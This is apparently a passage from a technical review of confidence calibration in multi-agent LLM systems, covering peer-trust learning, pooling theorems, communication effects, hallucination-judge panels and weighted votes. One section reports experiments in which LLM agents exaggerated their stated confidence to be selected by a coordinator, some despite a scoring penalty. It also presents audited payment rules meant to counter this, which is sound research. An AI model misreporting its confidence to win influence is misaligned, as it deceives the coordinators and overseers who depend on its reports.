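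For the final answers in the handoff, the Brier score fell from 0.450 for the accuracy-trained team to 0.195 for MASCAL, and AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82. The improvement partly carried over to longer chains of agents. On questions that required four steps, MASCAL was right 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the accuracy-trained team, and its AUROC was 0.76. But its Brier score of 0.174 was worse than the 0.161 it would have gotten by reporting 20% confidence for every answer. As with the trained predictors in the previous section, ranking held up better than calibration on harder questions.

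### Judging peers by their past answers

MASCAL's downstream agent relies on what the upstream agent reports about itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent judge its peers by their past answers, not their stated confidence. The agent sees five earlier questions with four peers' answers to each, then a new question with the same peers' answers. The agent is not told which past answers were right, so it has to work that out from its own knowledge.

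When models received everything at once, they tended to ignore the history. Zhou and colleagues showed this with two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. They swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so that trusting the better record led to the wrong answer. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics problems with the peers' current reasoning included, the swap only lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it must have been judging mainly by that reasoning.

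Epistemic Context Learning works in two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the history and names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it sees that choice, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. Training rewards the first stage for naming the reliable peer and the second for answering correctly. The two stages need to be separate. Adding the first stage's reward to a one-stage model lowered its accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% because the model learned to pick the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

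The main tests used one peer that was always right and three that gave plausible wrong answers. The results below cover 90 MMLU-Pro questions, with the peers' answers shown but not their reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer to the new question and a previously unreliable peer gives the right one.

| Model | No peers | Current answers only | With judgment of past record | Once reliable peer wrong |
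|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The past record helped every model, but misplaced trust left every model worse off than if it had ignored its peers. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from the record and lost the most when the record was misleading. In a version where it wrote a free-form summary of its peers instead of naming one, it fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. Zhou and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the models use the record, and warn about relying too much on peers that later fail.

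Only the two Qwen models received the special training. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 70.0% to 83.3%, but Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher without it (84.4% compared with 82.2%). The method also needs an agent that can recognize correct answers. On the harder GPQA questions, the trained Qwen3-8B identified the reliable peer only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and more than 90% for Gemini 3 Flash.

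An agent can tell a peer that is always right from one that is always wrong after five questions, but real agents are usually closer in accuracy. If one peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will score at least as high over five questions in about 36% of cases, even if the agent grades every answer correctly. Naming a single peer also hides this uncertainty, whereas a calibration curve would at least show that a peer with 90% accuracy is wrong one time in ten.

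### When higher confidence wins influence

In the systems discussed so far, agents gain nothing by reporting high confidence. An agent may gain if a coordinator passes on only the most confident answers and the agent, or the company that runs it, benefits from being selected. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Epistemic Context Learning) studies how to keep reports honest in that case.

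Paying agents according to the Brier score is a natural first attempt, because it favors honest reports. But raising a report by d above the agent's true belief lowers the expected score by only d². If the higher report gets the agent selected and selection is worth b, exaggeration pays whenever

b > η × d²

where η is the weight of the score in the agent's payoff. Take an agent that believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right, with b = 0.04 and η = 1. It gains by exaggerating up to 20 points, so it will report just over 75% if that is the cutoff but stay at 60% if the cutoff is 85%. A larger η narrows the range but never closes it, because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration.

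A calibration curve learned from the agent's record does not solve this, because the amount of exaggeration depends on the other agents' reports, as the pull toward a previous report did. An agent can also report 95% instead of 80% if it knows the coordinator will lower a report of 80%.

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether language models exaggerate their confidence. Six agents, built on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, supplied web documents for 200 queries, and the coordinator used the two agents with the highest confidence. The label recorded whether an agent's contribution was relevant, not whether it was free of hallucination. When the instructions described a benefit from selection, average confidence rose by 22 points compared with simply asking again, and 96% of the agents that had been below the cutoff reported a number above it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced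 the average rise to 7 points, but 52% of those agents still crossed the cutoff. The benefit and the weight on the Brier score were both 1, so crossing the cutoff always gave a higher payoff under the formula, and the agents that stayed below it were not maximizing their payoff.

One known remedy is to subtract the value of selection from an agent's payment and then pay it by a Brier-type score, which leaves it nothing to gain from exaggeration. Zhou and colleagues add a charge for displacing other agents and a reward for being useful when selected. They also check only a random sample of answers. The payment is

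payment = −B − D + (z / ε) × [v × y + η × (1 − (r − y)²)]

where

- B is the benefit the agent gets from selection
- D is the loss to the other agents, measured by their own reports, because this agent took part
- z is 1 if the coordinator checks the answer and 0 if not, and ε is the chance of a check
- v is the value of the agent's position, or 0 if the coordinator did not select it
- y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
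- r is the reported confidence

Suppose there is one place, worth 1. The agent is 60% confident that it is right, and a rival reports 70%. If the agent reports 75%, it takes the place. It gains an expected 0.60 for being right, but loses 0.70 for displacing the rival and 0.0225 on its score, a net loss of about 0.12. Under the simpler remedy, it would lose only 0.0225 by exaggerating. The agent does best by reporting its true confidence under both rules, but a small miscalculation is less likely to make exaggeration look attractive under the new one.

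The proof that reporting confidence honestly is best relies on strong assumptions. The agents must settle their answers before they report confidence, care only about their expected payoff in the current round, and not collude. The coordinator must know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. It must also choose which answers to check without regard to the reports, and the answers it checks must include some it did not select.

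In a further test, language models could see the expected payoff of each possible report before choosing one:

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff | Same selection as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 33 points | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score, benefit subtracted | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited rule with displacement charge | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 85.5% |

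Subtracting the benefit accounted for most of the effect, and the simpler rule more often preserved the selection that honest reports would have produced. But the audited rule did better in simulations where the agents' payoff calculations contained errors. With moderate noise, misreporting changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under the audited rule, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one. When the coordinator misjudged the value of selection, even a 5% error cut the share of unchanged selections from 100% to 46.5% under the audited rule and to about 15% under the simpler one.

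Checking fewer answers leaves expected payments the same but makes actual payments vary more, because the payment rule divides by the probability of a check. When that probability was 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full checking, and the coordinator checked no agents on 54% of queries.

Honest reports can still be badly calibrated. The agents' initial confidence, which the rules are meant to recover, had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% for everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.14, and the two Qwen3 models scored 0.53 and 0.58. A coordinator with honest agents would therefore still need a separate correction for each one. An agent with a good Brier score can also exaggerate. In a simulation where a program chose the report that maximized each agent's reward under the score-only rule, DeepSeek's reports moved 67 points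 from its initial confidence on average, compared with about 20 for the Qwen3 models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this difference depends on how far each belief was from the cutoff and does not mean DeepSeek is the more strategic model.

### Correcting reports or training agents

Correcting an agent's stated confidence from outside the model works even when the coordinator can reach the model only through its developer's API, as with GPT-5 in the mazes. MASCAL requires access to the weights, and each version took between 9 and 31 hours to train on eight large GPUs. But training can improve discrimination, while adjusting a single agent's confidence with an increasing curve cannot. On Wikipedia questions, the upstream agent's AUROC was 0.87 with MASCAL and 0.79 with training for accuracy alone.

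MASCAL's advantage in calibration is less decisive. The accuracy-trained team had a Brier score of 0.450 in the handoff. Replacing the team's stated confidence with its average accuracy for every answer would have lowered that score to about 0.25, which is nearly four fifths of the improvement that MASCAL achieved. Fan and colleagues compared MASCAL with a debate method that fits calibration curves to token-based confidence, and MASCAL was much more accurate. However, the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what a separate curve for each accuracy-trained agent would have achieved.

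After training, an agent's expectations of its partners are also fixed. MASCAL's downstream agent learned from the reports of one upstream model, and every agent had the same base model. A developer might replace the upstream agent with one that is right more or less often when it reports 80% confidence. If a coordinator has labels for the new agent, it can fit a new calibration curve to that agent's reports without retraining the downstream agent.

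MASCAL rewards the upstream agent for stating confidence that matches the correctness of its own answer, whether or not the downstream agent accepts that answer. If a developer also rewarded the upstream agent for having its answers accepted, that reward would act like the benefit b in the selection problem, and training could teach the agent to exaggerate its confidence.

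## Shared errors: why corrected individuals can still form an overconfident group

A group of well-calibrated agents can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 / 0.520). If they always err together, they agree on every question and are right 80% of the time.

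Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases, so an analyst with unlimited labels would fit the same three calibration curves. The difference between 98.5% and 80% appears only when someone compares the three agents' answers to the same questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for K independent agents with accuracy p:

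P(unanimous answer is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

Real groups usually fall between the two extremes. In every row of this constructed table, each agent is right 80% of the time.

| How the three agents err | Share of answers that are unanimous | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98.5% |
| Never exactly two at once | 52% | 92.3% |
| Independently, but half the questions are easy | 64% | 95.0% |
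| Together on half the questions, independently on the rest | 76% | 86.3% |
| Always together | 100% | 80.0% |

In the second row, any two agents are both wrong on 4% of questions, as independence predicts (0.2²), but whenever two are wrong, the third is too. A coordinator that checked only pairs of agents would find no correlation and would trust unanimous answers too much.

In the third row, the agents get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones. The resulting miscalibration is partly the fault of the individual agents, because they state 80% confidence on every question. If they stated 100% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, the formula would correctly give 77% for a unanimous answer to a hard question, and the coordinator would need no further information about the group.

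The middle column can warn of shared errors without labels. Independent agents with 80% accuracy should disagree on 48% of questions, and a lower rate suggests that they share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit", but they caution that easy questions or unequal accuracies can also lower the rate, as in the third row. Measuring how reliable the unanimous answers are still requires labels.

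### Averaging calibrated forecasts

A coordinator that averages its agents' probabilities can make the opposite error and be underconfident. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two agents with separate evidence each give it 80%. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the claim is true 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, of the time, but the average is still 80%.

This is an instance of the theorem on averages mentioned in the section on human raters. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved it for any weighted average that gives some weight to at least two distinct forecasts. For a simple average of two forecasts, the proof is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the forecasts, a their average, and Y the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). Because each forecast is calibrated, the mean of p₁ × Y equals the mean of p₁², and likewise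 for p₂. It follows that

E[a × (Y − a)] = ¼ × E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

If the average were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. Because the average has no overall bias, a positive value means that events tend to happen more often than a high average predicts and less often than a low one predicts. The average is therefore underconfident, and it becomes more so as the forecasts differ more.

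Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. They also explained that averaging often works well in practice because real forecasts tend to be overconfident and averaging offsets this. If a coordinator corrects each agent's overconfidence before averaging, it removes the error that averaging would have offset, so the average needs its own correction. The coordinator can fit a curve to the average or, as *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes, drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

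Averaging probabilities is still right when each report applies to a different reading of an ambiguous question. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) covers this case as well as the two described for human raters: adding log-odds (which multiplies the odds) for independent evidence, and averaging log-odds for repeated evidence. For reports of 30% and 80%, adding log-odds gives 63%, averaging log-odds gives 57%, and averaging probabilities gives 55%. All three favor "yes", so you could not tell which rule fits by counting right answers.

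Multiplying odds also counts the base rate twice, which distorts the result unless the base rate is 50%. Suppose 20% of claims are true, and two agents with independent evidence each raise their estimate for one claim to 50%. Correcting for the double count gives combined odds of 1 × 1 × (0.8 / 0.2), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Averaging the estimates or multiplying their odds without the correction would give 50%.

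### Testing a claim of systematic bias

Wang (2026) argues in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* that when calibrated models have positively correlated beliefs and each tries to minimize its own Brier score, their average systematically underestimates the probability of uncommon events. Wang reports that in a simulation with five agents and a 30% base rate, the average was 0.375 too low and the share of missed events rose from 2.8% to 20.3%.

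The proof assumes that the true probability of the event equals the average of the agents' beliefs. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem rules this out if the beliefs are calibrated and differ from one another. Wang's own derivation shows the conflict. With two agents, when the first believes b₁, the event happens with probability

½ × (b₁ + the average of b₂ given b₁)

Wang points out that this generally differs from b₁, but a difference means the first agent was miscalibrated from the start. An agent that reports the new number has only recalibrated itself, so its reports average out to the base rate and cannot produce a systematic shortfall.

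The predicted size of the shortfall rests on an algebra error. Wang considers an agent that lowers all its reports by a constant δ. With b for the agent's belief and y for the outcome, the expected gain is

−δ² + 2δ × E[b × (1 − y) − (1 − b) × y]

The expression in brackets simplifies to b − y, which averages to zero because the beliefs match the base rate. The gain is therefore −δ², so it is best not to shift at all. Wang gets a shortfall by substituting a different expression that does not average to zero.

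The simulations do not fit the theory either. The theory predicts no bias without correlation, but with five agents the bias was −0.353 when beliefs were uncorrelated and −0.357 when the correlation was 0.5. An average of probabilities also cannot be 37.5 points below a base rate of 30%, because it would be negative.

Wang also combined five conventional classifiers on three real data sets, two on network intrusions and one on card fraud. The classifiers' probabilities had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, yet the combined forecast under the Brier rule had an expected calibration error of only 0.001 to 0.018. Calibrated models can form a miscalibrated average, as the paper's title suggests, but the established result is that the average is underconfident in both directions, not that it tends to miss rare events.

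Another of Wang's experiments combined four conventional classifiers with four versions of DeepSeek V4-Pro, each with a different prompt, to detect network attacks. Wang weighted each agent by how much it improved the group's result. The version that reasoned step by step received 40% of the weight, although it was the second least accurate agent on its own. Its contribution to this group could not have been predicted from its own record. The weighted group missed 29.6% of attacks, compared with 38.6% under the Brier rule, but raised more false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 77.3%, below the best single classifier's 78.9%.

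### How communication changes agreement

Agents can share errors because they have similar training or read one another's answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. They made 20 agents by combining four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4) with five prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that asks for similar problems first. They took the most common answer as the group's answer.

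The questions came from five benchmarks: TriviaQA, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of difficult reasoning task) and TruthfulQA. The labels mark answers as right or wrong, and only TruthfulQA was designed to elicit false statements that people widely believe.

Huang and colleagues compared agents that answered independently with agents that communicated in one of four patterns. In the table, added correlation is how much more strongly two agents tend to be right or wrong together than when they answer independently. The next two columns compare each agent's answer with the one it gave alone. The last column uses the panel answer's share of the votes as its confidence.

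| Pattern | Added correlation | Right answers that became wrong, TruthfulQA | Wrong answers that became right, TriviaQA | ECE of vote share, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | – | – | – | 0.180 |
| Hub: one agent sees all the others' answers | 0.01 | 23% | 16% | 0.176 |
| Tree: agents above the bottom level see two answers each | 0.07 | 31% | 31% | 0.148 |
| Debate: all agents see all first answers, then revise | 0.12 | 26% | 40% | 0.146 |
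| Chain: each agent sees all earlier answers | 0.18 | 32% | 35% | 0.195 |

Even without communication, the errors of two agents with different models and prompts had an average correlation of about 0.35. Some of this presumably reflects question difficulty, as in the third row of the three-agent table. Using the same model added 0.10, while using the same prompt added only 0.01. Giving one model five different prompts therefore does little to make its errors independent.

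The hub pattern suggests that many of the changed answers Huang and colleagues attribute to communication have another cause. In that pattern, 19 of the 20 agents see no other agent's answers, yet 23% of the right answers on TruthfulQA became wrong. Most of these changes must come from agents answering differently when asked a second time. The share of right answers that became wrong was only nine points higher in the chain pattern, at 32%. Communication has a clearer benefit on TriviaQA, where debate corrected 40% of wrong answers and the hub pattern only 16%.

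### Two ways that vote share misleads

Huang and colleagues describe two problems with using vote share as confidence. They call the first diversity-induced underconfidence. If eight of 20 agents give the same answer to a math problem and the other 12 give 12 different answers, the leading answer has only 40% of the votes but is probably right. In their data, vote share was too low as a measure of confidence for independent agents on GSM8K.

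Vote share can also understate the majority's accuracy on yes-or-no questions when errors are independent. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 14 agents, each right 70% of the time, split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, although its vote share is 57%.

The second problem is communication-induced overconfidence, in which agents adopt a wrong answer from one another and raise its vote share. This happened in the chain pattern on TruthfulQA. The two problems have opposite effects on vote share, which may explain why it was better calibrated after debate than with independent agents. The leading answer's vote share had often been too low, and debate raised it.

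A single curve fitted to vote share cannot correct both problems, for the same reason that a pooled curve could not correct both agents A and B. A separate curve for each pattern would help, but it would still assign the same confidence to every 70% share within a pattern.

### Comparing a panel with and without communication

Huang and colleagues' method, CAGE-CAL, estimates the probability that a panel's answer is right from two graphs. One graph describes the agents after they communicated, and the other describes the same agents answering the question alone. Each agent is a node with 23 numbers, including its token-based confidence, whether it supports the panel's answer, and a 16-number summary of its answer's text.

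A link between two agents records whether one could see the other's answer and how often both were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. With only 20 questions, correlations of 0.2 in either direction can easily arise by chance. CAGE-CAL also groups agents that share a model, a prompt, an answer or a source of communication, which can capture dependence that pairwise links miss. In the graph without communication, the method removes the links and groups that come from seeing other agents' answers.

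The same neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers, h_after for the communicating agents and h_alone for the independent ones. A final predictor then calculates

P(panel's answer is right) = g(h_after, h_alone, h_after − h_alone, benchmark)

The difference is meant to capture how communication changed the panel, but it also includes random changes between the two runs, which the hub pattern showed to be common. The graph without communication comes from a second run, so each new question must be run twice, with and without communication.

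The researchers used 500 questions per benchmark, with 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They ran each question three times under every pattern. The table averages the results over all benchmarks and patterns.

| Source of the panel's confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.728 |
| Vote share after Platt scaling | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.728 |
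| A language model that reads all the answers | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.706 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, trained on summaries of disagreement | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling removed more than half of the calibration error but left AUROC unchanged, because it fits an increasing curve, which preserves the ranking of the scores. Telling the language model which communication pattern the agents had used raised its AUROC only from 0.706 to 0.713.

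CAGE-CAL's advantage over DiscoUQ-LLM varied widely between benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.905 against DiscoUQ-LLM's 0.659 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.777 against 0.641 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.840 against 0.832 on GSM8K. The first two benchmarks account for three quarters of the average gain.

Modeling shared errors probably did not produce most of this gain. Huang and colleagues found weaker error correlations on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro than on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, where CAGE-CAL gained less. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have different answer formats, so the network may instead have used the summaries of answer text to recognize the kinds of task that panels usually get wrong. Removing the answer text would test this, but all the reported ablations keep it in the graphs.

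The ablations also suggest that the comparison between the two graphs contributed little:

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics with decision trees | 0.080 | 0.748 |
| Graph after communication only | 0.070 | 0.813 |
| Graph without communication added | 0.068 | 0.819 |
| Groups of agents added | 0.068 | 0.826 |
| Training objective with a Brier penalty (full method) | 0.056 | 0.836 |

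Adding the second graph raised AUROC by 0.006, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.01. A coordinator could probably skip the extra run in which the agents don't communicate, with little loss in AUROC.

CAGE-CAL transferred to new communication patterns. When Huang and colleagues left one pattern out of training and tested on it, CAGE-CAL had an average AUROC of 0.822 and an expected calibration error of 0.066. DiscoUQ-LLM's calibration error rose to 0.158 in the same test. The agents and benchmarks stayed the same, so the test does not show how well CAGE-CAL would work with new agents or new kinds of questions.

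The confidence scores also helped choose between patterns. For each question, the researchers ran all five patterns and kept the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL confidence. Accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best single pattern on each benchmark and 65.0% for choosing the answer with the highest vote share. A perfect choice would have reached 73.4%. Most of the improvement again came from BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro.

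None of the baselines corrected each agent's confidence separately and then combined the results. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain individual calibration curves could have achieved.

### What each correction can fix

Suppose the three agents in the first example each stated 95% confidence instead of 80%. A coordinator that multiplied their odds would assign 99.99% confidence to a unanimous answer. Correcting each agent's confidence to 80% would lower this to 98.5%. If the agents always err together, the right figure is 80%, and the remaining 18.5-point error comes from how the coordinator combines their confidence. Adjusting the individual calibration curves can't remove that error without making the agents' own confidence wrong.

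An individual calibration curve needs labels for one agent's answers, so each agent can answer different questions. A group correction needs labeled questions that all the agents have answered, under the communication pattern that the coordinator will use.

The simplest group correction records how often the majority is right for each split of the votes. The agents who found half the questions easy were right in 95% of their unanimous answers. With 100 labeled questions, about 64 answers would be unanimous, and their measured accuracy would have a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too large to distinguish 95% reliably from the 98.5% expected if the agents' errors were independent. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

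A single scaling factor for the combined log-odds needs fewer labels, but it may not fit every split. For the agents that err together on half the questions, multiplying the summed log-odds by 0.44 gives the correct 86% confidence for unanimous answers. For two-to-one splits, the same factor gives 65%, although the majority is right 80% of the time. The scaled confidence is too low there because these agents disagree only on questions where their errors are independent.

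The coordinator should fit the group correction after the individual curves, since changing an agent's curve changes the combined number. It also has to recheck the group correction when it replaces an agent or lets agents see more of one another's answers, even if every individual curve still fits.

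## Panels of models that judge answers

A coordinator can also ask models to judge an answer that another agent has given. For example, a judge shown the answer "1931" might call it a hallucination with 90% confidence. The verdict then counts as the judge's answer, and the correctness label records whether the verdict was right. Judges need correcting, both individually and as a group, for the same reasons as agents that answer questions.

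### How hallucination judges differ

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges using hallucination labels. (This group is different from the one that proposed the unified definition of hallucination.) Five were decision models (jev, d1, clef, pplx and GPT-6 Luna), which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose language model that stated its own probabilities. Running GPT-6 Sol on all the test items cost about $31, compared with 21 cents for pplx.

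The 9,852 items came from six datasets and covered five types of error. The table shows overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) and the AUROC of the judges' confidence, both averaged over the five decision models.

| Type of error | Datasets | Items | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,621 | 7 points | 0.70 |
| Invents facts or overclaims | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,616 | 8 points | 0.75 |
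| Conflicts with a supplied text or lacks support in it | RAGTruth | 2,675 | 7 points | 0.74 |
| Contradicts itself | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 1,646 | 13 points | 0.70 |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 | 14 points | 0.64 |

The last type is very broad. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains spaces when the user asked for none.

The decision models were similar in discrimination, with an average AUROC between 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.73 for clef and pplx. They differed more in calibration:

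| Judge | Overconfidence | ECE | Median calibration slope | Errors made at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jev, d1, clef and pplx | 4 to 12 points | 0.083 to 0.136 | 0.54 to 0.96 | 10% to 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 points | 0.187 | 0.44 | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 16 points | 0.157 | 0.36 | 69% |

Platt scaling would multiply the log-odds by the slope. Without the shift, GPT-6 Sol's slope of 0.36 would lower a 95% probability of hallucination to 74%, while clef's slope of 0.96 would lower it to 94%.

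The last column partly reflects how often each judge reports at least 90% confidence. GPT-6 Sol did so for 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts contained 69% of its errors, so they were wrong about four fifths as often as its average verdict. For clef, the figures were 25% and 10%, so its most confident verdicts were wrong two fifths as often as its average verdict. High confidence is therefore much more informative from clef than from GPT-6 Sol.

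These differences are large enough to justify a separate curve for each judge, but much of the error would remain. Among the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. For each of these models, accuracy at a given confidence also depended on the type of error. GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 31 points when checking responses against a supplied text, compared with 18 points on average. A coordinator therefore needs labels for the kind of hallucination it is meant to catch.

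### What a verdict is worth

Judges with the same overall accuracy can also make opposite errors. The next table covers RAGTruth, where 35% of the responses contain a hallucination. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated responses that the judge caught and the share of clean responses that it passed. The last two columns follow from the error rates and the 35% base rate.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | "Hallucinated" verdicts that are right | "Clean" verdicts that are right |
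|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 92% | 85% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | 43% | 96% |

When pplx reports a hallucination, it is nearly always right, while GPT-6 Sol is wrong about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's "clean" verdicts are more reliable than pplx's. A calibration curve that uses only the judge's confidence mixes the two kinds of verdict, so each judge may need one curve for "hallucinated" and another for "clean".

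Even then, the average doesn't show which hallucinations a judge misses. On RAGTruth, pplx caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one.

Liu and colleagues also combined the three best decision models for each type of error. A majority vote beat the best single judge by about one point on the two factual types but did worse on the other three. Equal votes let two weak judges outvote a strong one. A cascade worked better. It accepted the best judge's verdict unless the confidence was unusually low, in which case it went to the next judge. Because the judges used the confidence scale so differently, the cascade sent on a fixed share of each judge's verdicts, those with the lowest confidence, instead of using one threshold for all judges. Balanced accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the first three types in the table of errors, but there was no gain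 on self-contradictions, where the judges shared more of their errors.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

A coordinator can instead keep every vote and give more weight to the better judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compares this with the common practice of keeping only the most accurate judges. Each judge sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The method has three steps:

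1. Count how many of a judge's n labeled verdicts were right, c, and give the judge the weight ln((c + 1) / (n − c + 1)).
2. Add the weights of the judges that chose the first answer, subtract the weights of those that chose the second, and convert the total from log-odds to a probability.
3. Fit a calibration curve to the combined probability.

A judge with 70 right verdicts out of 100 gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 7 out of 10 gets 0.69. Adding 1 to the counts of right and wrong verdicts shrinks the weight of a judge with a short record toward zero, the weight of a coin flip, rather than toward the panel's average.

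Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that weighting each expert's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the expert's accuracy, gives the best possible decisions. The proof assumes that the experts err independently and that the coordinator has each expert's exact accuracy.

Under this rule, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. Their weights are ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85 and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and the negative weight reverses the first judge's vote. If the two answers are equally likely to be better before the vote and the 30% judge votes for the first, the second is better with 70% probability.

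Suppose three independent judges have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30%. The 70% judge chooses the first answer and the other two choose the second. The majority favors the second answer, but the odds in favor of the first are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 1.36

or a probability of 58%. If the coordinator had discarded the 30% judge for its low accuracy, the probability would have been 37%, and it would have picked the other answer.

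Li proves a bound on the panel's error rate that has the same symmetry:

error rate ≤ ½ × Π 2√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

Here pₖ is the accuracy of judge k, and Π multiplies over all the judges. Changing a judge's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3 leaves the product the same. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time contributes nothing. More generally, a coordinator that had the true frequencies could never do worse by adding a judge, since it could ignore that judge's votes.

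In practice, a coordinator has to estimate each judge's accuracy. Two judges in Li's experiments were right 41% and 45% of the time on the LLMBar benchmark. With about 210 labels, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the judge at 45% could easily be performing at chance. Li recommends removing any judge whose accuracy is more than two standard errors below 50%, which is more cautious than the theorem. This rule would remove a judge with 30 right verdicts out of 100, although in theory its reversed vote is valuable.

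### All the judges or the best five

Li tested the method on four benchmarks whose labels show which of two answers is better, but not whether the worse one contains a hallucination. Many of the judges were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to the right answer). Lower is better, and always giving 50% results in a log loss of 0.693.

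| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Before a final curve corrected the combined probability, using only the best judges helped. On JudgeBench, all 38 judges together had a log loss of 1.22 and an accuracy of 74%, while the best five had a log loss of 0.59 and an accuracy of 79%. Many of the judges were related, so summing their log-odds made the full panel far too confident, and its log loss was worse than that of always predicting 50%. With the correction, the full panel did better than the best five.

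The curve is a form of beta calibration, which adds a parameter to Platt scaling:

corrected probability = expit(a × ln p + b × ln(1 − p) + c)

Platt scaling is the special case b = −a. Separate values let the curve correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

### Losses that are too low

A log loss of 0.006 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of 99.4%. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's votes, which were right 74% of the time on JudgeBench before the final curve was applied and 99.9% of the time afterward. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 84% to 100%. The curve's only input is the combined probability, and it largely preserves the order of the pairs, so it can change the panel's choices mainly by moving the cut-off. Moving the cut-off cannot correct a quarter of the choices if the right answer is first in about half of the pairs.

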